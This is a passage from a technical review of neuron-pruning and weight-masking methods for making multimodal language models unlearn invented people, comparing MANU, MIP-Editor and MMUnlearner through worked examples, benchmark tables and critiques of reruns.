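The ranking also depends on the retain set. Suppose neuron A responds to photos of anyone, so its activations on the retain set are again 0.8 on images and 0.2 on text. Neuron B barely activates on the retain set, with 0.10 on images and 0.05 on text. The table compares their scores under each method's absolute measure.

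| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set, image / text | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| Retain set, image / text | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| Score in Pochinkov and Schoots | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 | 0.9 / 0.075 = 12 |
| Score in MANU | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 | 0 / 0.33 = 0 |

MANU ranks neuron B below neuron A, which only detects that there is a photo. Yet neuron B looks like the one to remove, because it is twelve times as active on the people to forget as on the others and responds equally to their faces and their names.

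Whether this matters depends on how the model stores facts about a person. If one group of neurons holds Clara's profession for questions with her photo and another holds it for questions with her name, MANU could find both groups, since its scores ignore the direction of the difference. If the same neurons are used for both formats, MANU tends to miss them. Balaji and colleagues found that text training transferred to pictures of written requests, which suggests at least some sharing, though they studied harmful requests rather than facts about people. A preference for one format is less of a problem if the goal is only to stop the model recognising Clara in photos.

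### The variance score has no upper limit

Real activations vary from example to example, so the variance score would raise neuron B's overall score. If its activation had a standard deviation of 0.1 in each format on the forget set and 0.02 on the retain set, its overall score would rise from 0 to about 0.13, still far below neuron A's score of 1.

When activations are larger, the variance score mostly determines the overall score. The other three scores are fractions between 0 and 1 (or the square root of one), so together they can't exceed 3, while the variance score grows in proportion to the activations. A neuron with a standard deviation of 20 in both formats on the forget set and 10 on the retain set has variance scores of 28.3 and 14.1. Its overall score then lies between about 1.7 and 2.2 whatever the other three scores are, close to the ratio of its standard deviations, which is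 2. For such a neuron, MANU's score hardly measures modality. It is close to using the standard deviation of the activations, which Pochinkov and Schoots had already tried.

MANU doesn't put its four scores on a common scale, and the typical size of activations differs between models and between layers of the same model. The same formulas can therefore select neurons mostly by their modality gap in one model or layer and mostly by their spread in another.

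The absolute and root-mean-square scores, by contrast, ignore activation size altogether. A neuron with mean activations of 0.008 and 0.002 has the same absolute importance as neuron A, although it contributes almost nothing to the model's output. If many neurons like this reach the top 2%, removing them will change very little.

The vision encoder doesn't run on text-only questions. If MANU counts the missing activations as zero, every neuron in the encoder that responds to images at all scores 1 on the three bounded measures, on both the forget set and the retain set, so only the variance score can distinguish these neurons.

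### Results in the MANU paper

The MANU paper uses MLLMU-Bench and the same loss-based baselines as Liu and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote the MANU paper. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B when the task is to forget 10% of the invented people (50). Each figure averages accuracy across questions with an image and text-only questions.

| Method | People to forget | Test set | Retain set | Real celebrities |
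|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla model | 49.15% | 47.41% | 46.68% | 51.80% |
| Gradient difference | 41.60% | 39.08% | 43.71% | 40.94% |
| NPO | 47.40% | 46.42% | 44.81% | 47.89% |
| MANU, 2% pruned | 38.36% | 37.24% | 44.89% | 48.02% |
| MANU, 5% pruned | 37.79% | 35.45% | 41.60% | 45.04% |
| MANU, 10% pruned | 34.81% | 32.93% | 34.22% | 43.10% |

At 2% pruning, accuracy fell by 10.8 points on the people to forget and by only 1.8 on the retain set. The 10.8-point drop is nearly half the distance from the original score to the 25% expected from guessing. Random damage would lower accuracy on both sets by similar amounts, so this is evidence of selective forgetting in that experiment. Accuracy on the test set fell almost as much as on the forget set, so the forgetting wasn't tied to particular photos or wordings.

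MANU clearly forgot more than NPO and did no more damage. It beat gradient difference by 3.2 points on the people to forget, but this could be chance, because with 500 questions each score has a standard error of a little over two points. The difference in side effects is much clearer, with gradient difference lowering accuracy on celebrities by 10.9 points and MANU by 3.8.

The written answers show the same pattern. GPT-4o rated their factual accuracy on a scale from 1 to 10. For questions about the people to forget, the average fell from 6.40 with the vanilla model to 3.48 with MANU and 3.16 with gradient difference. On the retain set, it fell only from 5.44 to 5.35 with MANU, but to 3.28 with gradient difference.

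Pruning more neurons brought little extra forgetting. Pruning 10% of neurons instead of 2% lowered accuracy by another 3.6 points on the forget set and another 10.7 on the retain set. The total losses at 10% were 14.3 and 12.5 points, so most of the selectivity was gone. Cloze results deteriorated even sooner in the experiment where 5% of the people were to be forgotten. Pruning 5% of the neurons reduced the share of gaps filled correctly from 25.8% to 13.5% for the forget set and from 27.8% to 10.0% for the retain set.

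Idefics2-8B forgot more. With 10% of the people to forget, MANU lowered accuracy on them from 54.48% to 37.01% and accuracy on the retain set from 47.52% to 43.07%. Gradient difference forgot equally well (36.60%) but lowered the retain set to 36.82%. NPO reached 42.91% and 42.39%, so it caused about as much damage as MANU for much less forgetting. (A second table, on pruning rates, gives different figures for MANU in this setting. All sixteen numbers in that row are identical to those for the experiment with 15% of the people to forget, so they are probably a copying error.)

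The MANU paper also charts questions with an image separately from text-only questions. On LLaVA, the loss-based methods caused more forgetting on image questions than on text questions, while MANU caused about the same amount on both, as it was designed to do.

MANU's developers call it "a preliminary study" and list several limits. They tested it only on invented people whom the models had learned about through fine-tuning, not on harmful content, copyrighted material or the established text-only benchmarks. The results were sensitive to the pruning rate, and the developers had not yet found the best balance between forgetting and retaining knowledge. They also did not test whether an attacker could recover the unlearned knowledge.

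### Two reruns that found little forgetting

*Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, which introduces MIP-Editor, includes MANU as a baseline and reports the two question formats separately. The table shows accuracy before and after MANU with 5% of the people to forget. (On CLEAR, the text-only questions have no multiple-choice version.)

| Model and benchmark | Image, people to forget | Image, retain set | Text, people to forget | Text, retain set |
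|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MLLMU-Bench | 56.80% → 56.00% | 51.56% → 52.11% | 50.40% → 48.80% | 52.59% → 52.19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MLLMU-Bench | 39.20% → 36.00% | 37.72% → 34.47% | 49.60% → 30.80% | 47.20% → 34.65% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CLEAR | 44.68% → 43.62% | 43.54% → 42.28% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, CLEAR | 72.34% → 78.72% | 73.42% → 77.97% | – | – |

MANU had almost no effect on LLaVA. The fall from 56.80% to 56.00% is a difference of one question out of 125. With 10% of the people in the forget set, accuracy on image questions rose slightly, from 52.80% to 53.20%. On CLEAR, the less reliable benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL became better at recognising the people to forget, but it improved almost as much on the retain set.

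The one large fall is on Qwen2.5-VL's text questions with 5% of the people to forget, where accuracy fell from 49.60% to 30.80%. No whole number of correct answers out of 125 gives 30.80%, so that figure may be slightly off. Even if it is roughly right, accuracy on the retain set's text questions also fell by 12.6 points. Text accuracy fell less with larger forget sets, from 54.80% to 48.40% at 10% and from 49.87% to 41.60% at 15%. At 15% the retain set lost only 1.9 points, so MANU did achieve some selective forgetting on this model. But at 5% the model forgot more in text than in images, which is the kind of imbalance MANU should prevent.

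*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reran MANU on MLLMU-Bench with 10% of the people to forget. It tried pruning settings of 2, 5 and 10 and kept the one with the best average of forgetting and usefulness. After MANU, accuracy on the people to forget rose from 38.78% to 41.22%, and the paper's combined forgetting score, for which higher is better, fell from 0.687 to 0.684.

The rise in accuracy means little by itself. A model that Chen and colleagues trained without data on the people to be forgotten scored 36.73%, only two points below the vanilla model, so unlearning had little accuracy to remove. They also tested how well each measure separates models that had learned the facts from models that had not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Multiple-choice accuracy scored only 0.604.

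The probability the model gives the true answer did much better on that test, at 0.924, and is the most informative result for MANU. The vanilla model gave the true answers an average probability of 0.499, and the model trained without the people to forget gave them 0.254. MANU lowered the vanilla model's figure to 0.469, about an eighth of the way to 0.254.

ROUGE-L on the forget set rose from 0.242 to 0.402, although unlearning should lower it. It rose by a similar amount on the retain set (0.231 to 0.430). It is implausible that deleting neurons added knowledge. More likely, pruning changed how the model phrases its answers, which can raise word overlap without adding facts.

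### What could explain the conflict

The pruning rate is one possible explanation. The MIP-Editor paper gives none for MANU. Its table of settings lists epochs, a learning rate and LoRA adapters for every unlearning method, although MANU uses no training. If its LLaVA run pruned far fewer than 2% of the neurons, that would explain the nearly unchanged scores. A low rate can't easily explain the results of Chen and colleagues, who tried rates up to 10%. However, they may have ended up with the mildest setting, because their selection rule gives as much weight to what the model keeps as to what it forgets.

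Averaging over the two formats does not explain the difference between the two papers' results on LLaVA. In the MIP-Editor paper, the average for the people to forget falls from 53.6% to 52.4%, while the MANU paper reports a fall from 51.70% to 41.25% with the same model, benchmark and number of people. For Qwen2.5-VL, the average falls by 11 points, which is similar to the fall in the MANU paper. But the average for the retain set also falls by 7.9 points, about three times the 2.7 points that LLaVA lost in the MANU paper.

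Differences between models may explain some of the results on Qwen2.5-VL, which MANU's developers did not test. They can't explain the LLaVA results in the same way, because both papers used LLaVA-1.5-7B and their vanilla models' average scores were within two points of each other. Chen and colleagues' vanilla model scored much lower on the people to forget (38.78%, compared with 49.15% in the MANU paper), so their experiment left less room for a large effect.

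Small implementation choices could also affect which neurons MANU prunes. The scores depend on the threshold $\tau$ and on the examples used for each average, and the final ratio is sensitive to small values in the denominator. The version of MANU in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* appears to calculate retain-set importance from only a few examples instead of the full retain set. With so few examples, a neuron could by chance seem unimportant for the people the model should remember, which would move it to the top of the pruning ranking.

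The scoring formula may also explain why pruning with MANU left LLaVA's answers unchanged in the MIP-Editor paper. If the top of MANU's ranking contains many nearly inactive neurons, deleting thousands of them could have no effect on the answers. Consistent with this, a side experiment in the same paper found that removing MANU's five top-ranked neurons changed the model's output scores less than removing five neurons chosen by MIP-Editor. The explanation could be tested directly by measuring how active the pruned neurons are, or by comparing MANU with pruning the same number of neurons at random, a baseline missing from the MANU paper.

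The reruns warrant some caution because the MIP-Editor paper presents a competing method, and its team had little reason to tune MANU carefully. Chen and colleagues had less at stake and did tune MANU, but they tried only three settings, compared with 27 for NPO. Their result on answer probabilities is hard to reconcile with the large drop that MANU's developers reported. Until another group reproduces it on LLaVA, the drop is weak support for choosing MANU over gradient difference or NPO.

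## Editing paths of neurons across layers: MIP-Editor

MANU scores each neuron separately and prunes those with the highest scores. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, which introduces MIP-Editor, raises two objections to this. First, information in a transformer passes from layer to layer, so a neuron's importance can depend on the neurons before and after it, which separate scores don't measure. Second, a neuron that helps the model answer questions about Clara may also help it answer questions about other people, in which case pruning the neuron damages both. MIP-Editor therefore scores neurons together, as paths through the layers, and retrains the selected neurons after pruning them.

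### Integrated gradients for one neuron

The simplest measure of a neuron's influence is the gradient, which is how much the probability of the right answer changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. The gradient can be misleading. Suppose the model gives Clara's true profession a probability of 0.1 when a certain neuron is off. The probability rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation until the activation reaches 2, then stays at 0.9. At an activation of 3, the gradient is zero, yet switching the neuron off would cut the probability from 0.9 to 0.1.

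Integrated gradients solve this by turning the neuron up from zero in small steps and adding up the gradients along the way. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) applied the technique to feed-forward neurons in a text-only model:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar w}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar w\right)}{\partial w}$$

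Here $\bar w$ is the neuron's actual activation, $P$ is the probability of the right answer and $m$ is the number of steps, which was 20. For the neuron above, the gradient is 0.4 at the first 13 steps and zero at the other 7, so the score is $\tfrac{3}{20} \times 13 \times 0.4 = 0.78$. This is close to 0.8, the amount by which the probability of the right answer would fall without the neuron.

### Scoring several neurons together

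Even integrated gradients can miss redundant neurons when it scores them one at a time. Suppose neurons $a$ and $b$ are in different layers, both have an activation of 1, and the probability of the right answer is $0.1 + 0.8\min(a+b,\,1)$. Either neuron alone is enough to bring the probability to 0.9. If $b$ stays at 1 while $a$ rises from zero, the probability doesn't change, so $a$ scores zero, and $b$ scores zero for the same reason. But if both rise from zero together, the probability climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 by the halfway point, and the two neurons share a score of 0.8.

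*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) introduced a joint score of this kind for image models, along with the idea of a neuron path, which contains at least one important neuron from each layer. MIP-Editor adapts both. For the language model, its score is

$$\mathrm{IGI}(\mathbf w) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\tilde w_n \sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{\partial F\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\tilde{\mathbf w}\right)}{\partial w_l}$$

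where $\tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N$ are the activations of the selected neurons and $F$ is the probability of the right answer to a text-only question.

For the vision encoder, MIP-Editor uses questions with an image and squares the gradients:

$$\mathrm{IFI}(\mathbf z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\tilde z_n \sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial G\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\tilde{\mathbf z}\right)}{\partial z_l}\right)^{2}$$

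$G$ is the logarithm of the answer's probability. Its squared gradient is a common estimate of Fisher information, which measures how much a small change affects the model's predictions. The MIP-Editor paper argues that this measure suits vision encoders better because they have many redundant and correlated neurons. Squaring also removes the sign, so a neuron that makes the right answer less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely. Pruning a neuron that makes the right answer less likely would make the model more likely to reveal the fact.

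In the first printed formula, the double sum over $k$ and $l$ is the same for every $n$, so the score is the sum of the activations multiplied by the sum of the gradients. Suppose a path has one neuron with an activation of 1 and a gradient sum of $g$. Adding a second neuron just like it gives a score of $2 \times 2g = 4g$. Adding a neuron with an activation of 10 and no effect on the answer, and so a gradient of zero, gives $11 \times g = 11g$, which raises the score more. If the code follows the formula, MIP-Editor may select some neurons only because they are very active.

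### The greedy search

Scoring every possible path would take too much computation. Even a toy network with three layers of four neurons has 64 paths with one neuron per layer. MIP-Editor therefore uses a greedy search. It scores every neuron in the first layer and keeps the best one, then scores each neuron in the second layer together with the one it kept, and continues this way to the last layer. This takes 12 scores in the toy network. The search is still slow in a real model, so Li, Li and colleagues offer precomputed paths for Qwen2.5-VL on the project's code page, *MIP-Editor*.

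A greedy search can't undo an early choice. In the first layer it can only score single neurons, so if $a$ from the example above were in that layer, $a$ would score zero and the search would drop it before reaching $b$. The search would then never compute the pair's joint score.

MIP-Editor also searches for separate paths through the vision encoder and the language model, and it uses only text to find the language model's path. It can therefore miss neurons in the language model that matter only when the input includes an image. Using text alone is a surprising choice for a method meant to capture how information flows between images and text.

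### Zeroing the path and misdirecting the model

After finding the two paths, MIP-Editor sets the activations of their neurons to zero. It then freezes the rest of the model and trains only those neurons. They must be able to become active again during training, or training them would have no effect. Chen and colleagues describe the zeroing as a starting point for the training.

The training uses representation misdirection, which changes the vectors inside the model instead of its answers. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced the original version, RMU, in 2024 for text-only models. It takes the vector that leaves a chosen layer $l$, called the hidden state $h^{(l)}$, and has two losses:

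$$L^f = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left\lVert h_\theta^{(l)}(x) - v\right\rVert^2, \qquad L^r = \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left\lVert h_\theta^{(l)}(x) - h_{\theta_0}^{(l)}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

The forget loss $L^f$ pulls the hidden states of forget-set questions towards a random vector $v$, which carries no meaningful information for the later layers. The retain loss $L^r$ keeps the hidden states of retain-set questions the same as in the vanilla model, whose weights are $\theta_0$. The total loss is $L^f + \gamma L^r$, where $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms.

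In RMU, the target is $v = c\,u$, where $u$ is a random direction of length 1 and $c$ is a fixed number, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets out. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), published at the AAAI conference in 2025, found that RMU works when $c$ is larger than the hidden states' own length. That length differs between layers, so developers had to search for a new $c$ whenever they tried another layer. The paper's adaptive version, which MIP-Editor uses, scales the target automatically:

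$$v = \lambda\left\lVert h_{\theta_0}^{(l)}(x)\right\rVert u$$

For example, a hidden state of $(3, 4)$ has length 5. With $\lambda = 2$ and $u = (1, 0)$, the target is $(10, 0)$, and the forget loss starts at $(3-10)^2 + (4-0)^2 = 65$. Someone still has to choose $\lambda$ by trial and error, but one search can cover all layers.

The random direction has to stay the same throughout training. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested this with a related method on Zephyr-7B, a text-only model. A fixed direction lowered accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, from 54.4% to 26.5%. Redrawing the direction at every step failed to make the model forget because the updates cancelled out. MIP-Editor's pseudocode draws the direction once, before training, although the main text describes drawing one for each input. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*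 (2025) objects to using a random direction at all and replaces it with a vector of plus and minus ones, weighting each dimension by its importance for the forget set.

It isn't clear what MIP-Editor trains on besides its two misdirection losses. The paper describes an ordinary training loss on the correct retain-set answers and mentions it again in the appendix as part of training, but leaves it out of the final objective and the pseudocode. The misdirection losses alone can't train every path neuron. Both use the hidden state at layer $l$, which depends only on that layer and the ones before it, so path neurons in later layers get no gradient from either loss. The paper also gives no values for $\lambda$, $\gamma$, the layer $l$ or the number of neurons per layer, which another group would need to repeat the experiment.

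### Results on MLLMU-Bench

The table shows multiple-choice accuracy before and after MIP-Editor, for different shares of people to forget.

| Model and forget set | Image, people to forget | Image, retain set | Text, people to forget | Text, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 5% | 39.20% → 4.80% | 37.72% → 58.19% | 49.60% → 9.60% | 47.20% → 36.80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 10% | 37.20% → 5.20% | 37.91% → 45.26% | 54.80% → 36.40% | 46.59% → 46.15% |
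| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 15% | 38.67% → 6.67% | 37.50% → 55.66% | 49.87% → 33.06% | 46.98% → 46.36% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 5% | 56.80% → 38.40% | 51.56% → 47.22% | 50.40% → 36.80% | 52.59% → 47.34% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 10% | 52.80% → 32.00% | 51.67% → 41.07% | 52.40% → 33.20% | 52.34% → 38.53% |

The paper's headline figures come from the first row. Its "forgetting rate" of 87.75% is the relative fall from 39.20% to 4.80%, and its 54.26% improvement in retention is the relative rise from 37.72% to 58.19%. Every other method in the experiment left Qwen's image accuracy on the people to be forgotten at 32% or higher.

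The less dramatic results are more convincing. When Qwen had to forget 10% of the people, its accuracy on text questions fell by 18.4 points for those people and by only 0.4 for the retain set. When LLaVA had to forget 5%, its accuracy on image questions fell by 18.4 points on the forget set and 4.3 on the retain set. These drops were large and selective, and accuracy on the forget sets stayed above chance, as one would expect if the model had lost most of what it knew. The decline in LLaVA's written answers was less selective, with ROUGE-L on image questions falling from 0.558 to 0.342 for the forget set and from 0.495 to 0.355 for the retain set.

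### Which parts of the method do the work

The paper also tested MIP-Editor on Qwen with parts removed or replaced, again with 5% of the people to forget.

| Version | Image, people to forget | Image, retain set | Text, people to forget | Text, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla model | 39.20% | 37.72% | 49.60% | 47.20% |
| Full MIP-Editor | 4.80% | 58.19% | 9.26% | 36.31% |
| No misdirection | 43.60% | 46.00% | 42.80% | 52.08% |
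| Ordinary fine-tuning instead of misdirection | 46.40% | 42.23% | 34.40% | 31.62% |
| Misdirection on the full model, no pruning | 8.00% | 14.65% | 12.00% | 10.99% |
| Language-model path only | 36.00% | 31.60% | 41.60% | 45.99% |
| Vision path only | 32.00% | 33.46% | 49.60% | 47.55% |
| Neurons chosen by activation | 2.40% | 2.11% | 2.40% | 2.15% |

(The text figures for the full method differ slightly from those in the main results, and 43.60% and 42.80% don't correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 125, so small differences here mean little.)

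Misdirection causes most of the forgetting. Without it, image accuracy on the people to forget was 43.60%, slightly higher than before unlearning, so removing the path alone did not erase the knowledge. Applying misdirection to the full model lowered that accuracy to 8.00%, but accuracy on the retain set also fell sharply, to 14.65%. Training only selected neurons therefore seems to protect the rest of the model, at least for image questions.

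It is harder to tell whether the edited neurons have to be the ones on the paths. Choosing neurons by a simple activation score instead reduced accuracy to around 2% everywhere, which shows that the choice of neurons matters. But an edit tuned for one set of neurons may be too strong for another, and the test changed both the type of score and whether neurons were scored together. The paper doesn't test neurons selected by their individual integrated gradients, which would isolate the benefit of paths, or include a baseline of random neurons.

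Training only the vision path left text accuracy on the people to be forgotten unchanged at 49.60%, as expected for questions without an image. Training only the language-model path lowered it to 41.60%, and training both paths lowered it to 9.26%. The vision path can't have caused the extra fall directly, so the language-model neurons must have changed more when both paths were trained. One possible reason is that they were then also trained on questions with images. The paper presents the result as proof that both paths are necessary, but it could be an effect of the training data.

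### Paths compared with singly scored neurons

A separate experiment compared the two ways of choosing neurons more directly. It set all but the $k$ highest-ranked neurons in each layer of Qwen to zero and measured ROUGE-L on written answers. One ranking came from neuron paths and the other from MANU's separate scores.

With few neurons left, the model wrote poor answers under both rankings. With the path ranking, the answers improved once more than 32 neurons per layer remained, and were best at about 512. With MANU's ranking, the model needed about 8,192 neurons per layer, most of a layer in the language model, to write answers nearly as good.

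This is good evidence that the path ranking finds neurons the model needs to answer at all, but not that those neurons hold facts about particular people, since the paper describes the same pattern for the forget set and the retain set. MANU instead ranks neurons by a forget-to-retain ratio, so a neuron that every answer depends on ranks low by design. MIP-Editor computes its path scores without the retain set, so the scores can't distinguish a neuron that matters for Clara from one that matters for everybody. That would explain why the model needs training after pruning to repair the damage.

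### Accuracy far below chance

After MIP-Editor, Qwen correctly answered 6 of the 125 image questions (4.80%) about the people it was meant to forget. A model never trained on these people would get about 31 right by guessing. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) treats a model as guessing if its accuracy is within three standard deviations of chance, which is about 13% to 37% for 125 questions with four options. Both 4.80% and 9.60% are below this range.

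A model can score badly on this by recognising the right answer and avoiding it, in which case the information is still in the model. Someone who knew that the model had unlearned Clara could ask it a four-option multiple-choice question about her salary and rule out the option it chose. If the true answer were among the other three 95% of the time, a guess among them would be right 32% of the time instead of 25%. If the model consistently gave the true answer the lowest probability, anyone who could see the probabilities could identify the answer.

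The other way is to write something that isn't a valid option. The average scores for written answers suggest that this happened often. In one of the paper's examples from CLEAR, the unlearned model captioned a photo of Hina Ameen, who stands in a rocky landscape with a book, as "Maria Garcia stands in a lush meadow, holding a map". The full caption is fluent and false, but it shares so many words with the true one that its ROUGE-L score is 0.53. The average for the people the model was meant to forget was 0.07, so most answers must have been much less like a normal caption. Even the fluent caption is a poor result if the model should still describe pictures correctly, because it also gets the landscape and the book wrong, and the model didn't need to forget those.

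Researchers have measured the same problem more precisely in text-only models. *Compared to What?* (2026) compared unlearned versions of Qwen3 with a model that had never learned the facts. That model gave the true answers an average log-probability of −11.4. The log-probability was 8 units lower after unlearning with RMU, which makes an answer about 3,000 times less likely, and 23 to 46 units lower with NPO. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found a similar gap on TOFU. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO had a KL divergence of 0.7 to 1.2 from a retrained model, compared with about 0.1 for models edited to restore their earlier predictions. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) proves that when the forget set is a large random sample, a model that never saw it should score about the same on it as on other unseen data. Maximising the errors on the forget set therefore does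 not reproduce that model's behaviour.

Many papers still treat a lower score as better, with no lower limit. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, for example, treats lower accuracy on the forget set as stronger removal.

In the MIP-Editor paper, a small classifier was trained to tell from the model's outputs whether a question came from the forget set or the retain set. It was right more than 85% of the time after MIP-Editor, but only about half the time on MLLMU-Bench after the other methods. The paper presents this as a clean separation of the two kinds of knowledge, but it is a drawback for privacy because it lets an outsider work out whose data the developer removed.

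### Retain accuracy above the vanilla model

The rise on the retain set, from 37.72% to 58.19%, is far too large to be chance, since the set has more than 2,000 image questions. The misdirection losses are also not designed to produce such a rise. The retain loss is zero when the hidden states match those of the vanilla model, so it can keep the model from getting worse but can't train it to give new answers.

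The most likely explanation is extra training on the correct retain-set answers, through the loss that the final objective omits. This would also explain why the version without misdirection gained 8 points in image accuracy on the retain set, since deleting neurons should not improve a model's knowledge of biographies. But gradient difference also trains on the correct answers, and its score fell to 32.80% in the same experiment, so extra training may not be the full explanation.

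In any case, the improvement isn't retention. Extra training on the remaining people widens the gap between the two sets without removing anything about Clara. A fairer comparison would give the vanilla model the same extra training.

### CLEAR and two probable misprints

On CLEAR, MIP-Editor did not preserve Qwen's knowledge. When 5% of the people were to be forgotten, image accuracy fell from 72.34% to 3.19% on the forget set and from 73.42% to 24.05% on the retain set. Retain accuracy ended about as low when 1% and 10% were to be forgotten, at 25.82% and 31.39%. These results are weak evidence against MIP-Editor in particular, because CLEAR is the less stable benchmark and gradient difference, KL minimisation and NPO did even worse on the retain set in the 5% test. They do contradict the general claim that the method leaves other knowledge intact. On LLaVA, by contrast, retain accuracy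 rose from 43.54% to 52.66%.

One LLaVA score on CLEAR is almost certainly wrong. The table gives a ROUGE-L of 0.9690 for written answers about images of the people to forget, up from 0.3060 before unlearning. To score that high, the model would have had to learn the captions nearly word for word. A misplaced digit is more likely, although the AAAI proceedings version has the same number. An appendix table also gives 0.935 for Qwen on the 10% forget split of MLLMU-Bench, where 0.0935 would fit the neighbouring results.

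### Tests by other groups

Chen and colleagues, whose rerun of MANU found little forgetting, also tested MIP-Editor on MLLMU-Bench with 10% of the people to forget, trying 27 combinations of settings. MIP-Editor tied with gradient difference for the best overall score, 0.647, but their detailed results show hardly any forgetting. Accuracy on the people to forget rose by two points, and the average probability of the true answers fell by only 0.01, a third as much as after MANU. MIP-Editor scored well overall because it kept the model useful, and Chen and colleagues gave usefulness and robustness as much weight as forgetting. Even the model trained without the data had a lower overall score, 0.638.

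Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSE*, got nearly the opposite result. They ran MIP-Editor on LLaVA-1.5-7B with UMU-Bench, a benchmark that checks whether forgetting carries over between images and text. With 5% of the people in the forget set, image accuracy fell from 68.00% to 32.00% on the forget set and from 69.47% to 33.79% on the retain set. Text accuracy fell by 38 points on the forget set and 36 on the retain set. The model lost about as much knowledge of the people in the retain set as of those it was supposed to forget. Larger forget sets gave the same pattern.

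Li, Tan and colleagues developed a rival method, so they had little reason to tune MIP-Editor well. They concluded that finding the neurons related to a piece of knowledge doesn't determine how strongly to edit them, which would explain why the two tests conflict. Chen and colleagues' selection rule probably led them to choose a weak edit, as it may have done for MANU, whereas the edit in the *CAUSE* experiment was evidently too strong. Neither group found settings that reproduce the selective forgetting in the original paper, though some may exist between these two strengths.

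## Fine-tuning only selected weights: MMUnlearner

MIP-Editor trains whole neurons and freezes the rest of the model, whereas MMUnlearner (Huo et al., Findings of ACL, July 2025) selects individual weights to train. It can therefore update one weight leading into a neuron and freeze another. It has the narrower goal of stopping the model from recognising Clara in photos while leaving it able to answer text questions about her.

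### Squared gradients as a measure of importance

Averaging a weight's gradients over a dataset can hide its importance, because a change that helps one example may hurt another. Gradients of +2 and −2 average to zero, but their squares average to 4. MMUnlearner belongs to a family of methods that measure importance by squared gradients:

$$F_i(D) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y|x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]$$

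These numbers form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which MIP-Editor's vision score also draws on. If weight $i$ moves by a small amount $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about $\tfrac12 F_i\delta^2$, so a weight with a high $F_i$ can't move far without changing the model's answers. (Strictly, this requires answers drawn from the model's own predictions. Unlearning methods usually substitute the answers in the training data.)

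Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, used this measure to find weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the training data as a whole. They reasoned that such weights hold specialised information. A network's ability to recognise that a photo shows a person is usually no threat to privacy, but its ability to identify that person may be.

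### How MMUnlearner builds and uses its mask

Huo and colleagues calculate each weight's importance in the vanilla model for two datasets. The target set $T$ contains the image questions about the people to forget. The preserved set $P$ contains text questions about the same people, together with image and text questions about everyone else. (The printed definition attaches the other people's photos to the text questions instead of the image questions, presumably by mistake.) The mask is

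$$m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } F_i(T)/F_i(P) \ge \beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $\beta = 1$ throughout the experiments. A weight is therefore open to forgetting if it matters at least as much for the target set as for the preserved set.

Let $\ell_f$ and $\ell_r$ be the ordinary training losses on image questions from the forget set and the retain set. The update is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(m \odot \nabla \ell_f) - \eta\,\nabla \ell_r$$

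where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Without the mask, this is gradient difference. The mask applies only to the gradient of the forget loss, so the retain loss can still change every weight. The code that Huo and colleagues released takes a "gradient mask" as input and builds on an earlier project whose paper describes the same rule.

The formula printed in the MMUnlearner paper squares the gradient of the average loss instead of averaging the squared gradients. Taken literally, it would fail on a fully trained model. If the vanilla model had reached a minimum of its loss on $T$ and $P$ combined, the two sets' gradients would cancel at every weight:

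$$n_T\,g_T + n_P\,g_P = 0$$

Here $n_T$ and $n_P$ are the numbers of examples, and $g_T$ and $g_P$ are the average gradients. The ratio of their squares would then be $(n_P/n_T)^2$ for every weight, so the mask would allow updates to either all weights or none. Real training stops before that point, but a reliable mask still requires squaring the gradients of single examples or small batches.

### Four weights worked by hand

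The table shows four weights with invented gradients. Each gradient value is a typical size, the root mean square over one dataset, so squaring it gives the weight's importance for that dataset.

| Weight | Gradient on target set | Gradient on preserved set | Ratio of squares | Open to forgetting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.36 / 0.01 = 36 | Yes |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.64 / 1.00 = 0.64 | No |
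| C | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0025 / 0.0004 = 6.25 | Yes |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.01 / 0.16 = 0.06 | No |

Weight B has the largest gradient on Clara's photos, so changing it would make the model forget her face fastest. But B matters even more for the preserved set, so the mask stops the forget loss from changing it.

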